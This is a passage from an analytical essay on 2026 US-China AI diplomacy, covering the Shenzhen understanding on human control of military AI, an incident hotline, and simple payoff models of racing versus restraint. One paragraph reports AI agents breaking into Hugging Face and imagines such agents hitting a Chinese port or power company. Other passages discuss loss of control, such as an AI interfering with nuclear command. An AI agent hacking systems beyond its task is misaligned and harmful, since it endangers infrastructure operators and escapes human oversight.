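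In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to co-ordinate, prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more in private than Beijing wanted to publish, or Bessent may have presented a general sentiment as a commitment. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The words "major" and "involved" are so vague that an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in an hour would count as involved.

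Each government probably wants people to command its forces, so the understanding may hold in peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam radio signals, and an army might lose drones that had to wait for a human decision. Each side would also suspect that the other had already taken humans out of the decision. As in the arms-race game, each would have very little chance of verifying what the other was doing and a strong reason not to hold back alone.

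### Measures to build confidence

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control, because they limit nobody's AI, leave the balance of power unchanged, and have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to treat them as confidence-building measures and judge them by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Her piece was published between the September and November summits, but her description also fits what Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

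The incident channel could be valuable by that standard. If the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese port or power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States was attacking them. An American could have called to say it was an accident, but the officials would have had to trust him, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call would be more convincing if it came before the Chinese had noticed anything, or if it included a way to stop the agents, because an attacker would have little reason to give early warning or help end the attack.

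The record of previous channels is not encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Many people in China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the new mechanism also leaves out private companies, which may know about an incident before their governments do. By May, trade negotiators were handling most of the AI agenda in the talks, according to an analysis from Fudan University, and they would know little about a malfunction in a military command system. The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

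None of this has slowed the competition. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments could easily accept a confidence-building measure partly because it does not forbid such policies.

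### Is a shared fear of losing control enough?

Beijing and Washington may mean different things by "losing control" of AI. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers AI's risks to the regime and the Party as well as to international security. If a chatbot persuaded millions of Chinese people to doubt the Party, Beijing might see a serious loss of control where Washington might see free speech. An AI system that interfered with nuclear command would alarm both governments, so an agreement about that risk has better prospects than one about AI in general.

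Governments may also disagree about how likely they are to lose control of their AI. Suppose an ambitious government values dominance at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and losing control at −100. If it expects its rival to hold back and sees a chance *p* of losing control, racing is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. This is less than 10 when *p* is more than 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A government that put the risk at 20 per cent would hold back, even though it wanted to dominate its rival. One with the same values that put the risk at 5 per cent would race, though both could sincerely sign a statement that AI must stay under human control.

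If the more worried government raced as well, it would add a risk that it considered unacceptable. If it did nothing, it would expect either a disaster or its rival's dominance. It might therefore be more tempted than its confident rival to sabotage the other's project, and so could be the one to start the fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that without co-ordination, each state will act on its own estimate of the risk. They want governments to be as cautious as the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Few governments are likely to apply that principle to their main rival.

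Xi has sounded more worried about AI in public than Trump has. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards at the White House in September with Trump's resistance to curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same contrast in November. These statements are weak evidence of what either leader believes. China is slightly behind, and a country that is behind gains more from a general slowdown, just as the Soviet Union preferred limits on the weapons in which the United States led. Beijing would be more convincing if it slowed one of its own leading laboratories for safety reasons, because that would set back its own progress. The same step by Washington would be even more convincing, because it would put the American lead at risk.

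Evidence about the danger itself could do more to limit competition than statements of shared fear. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If tests convinced Washington that its risk of losing control was 25 per cent, it would stop, even if its opinion of China had not changed. It would then want Beijing to see the results, and Beijing would have to decide whether they were genuine or an attempt to hold China back.
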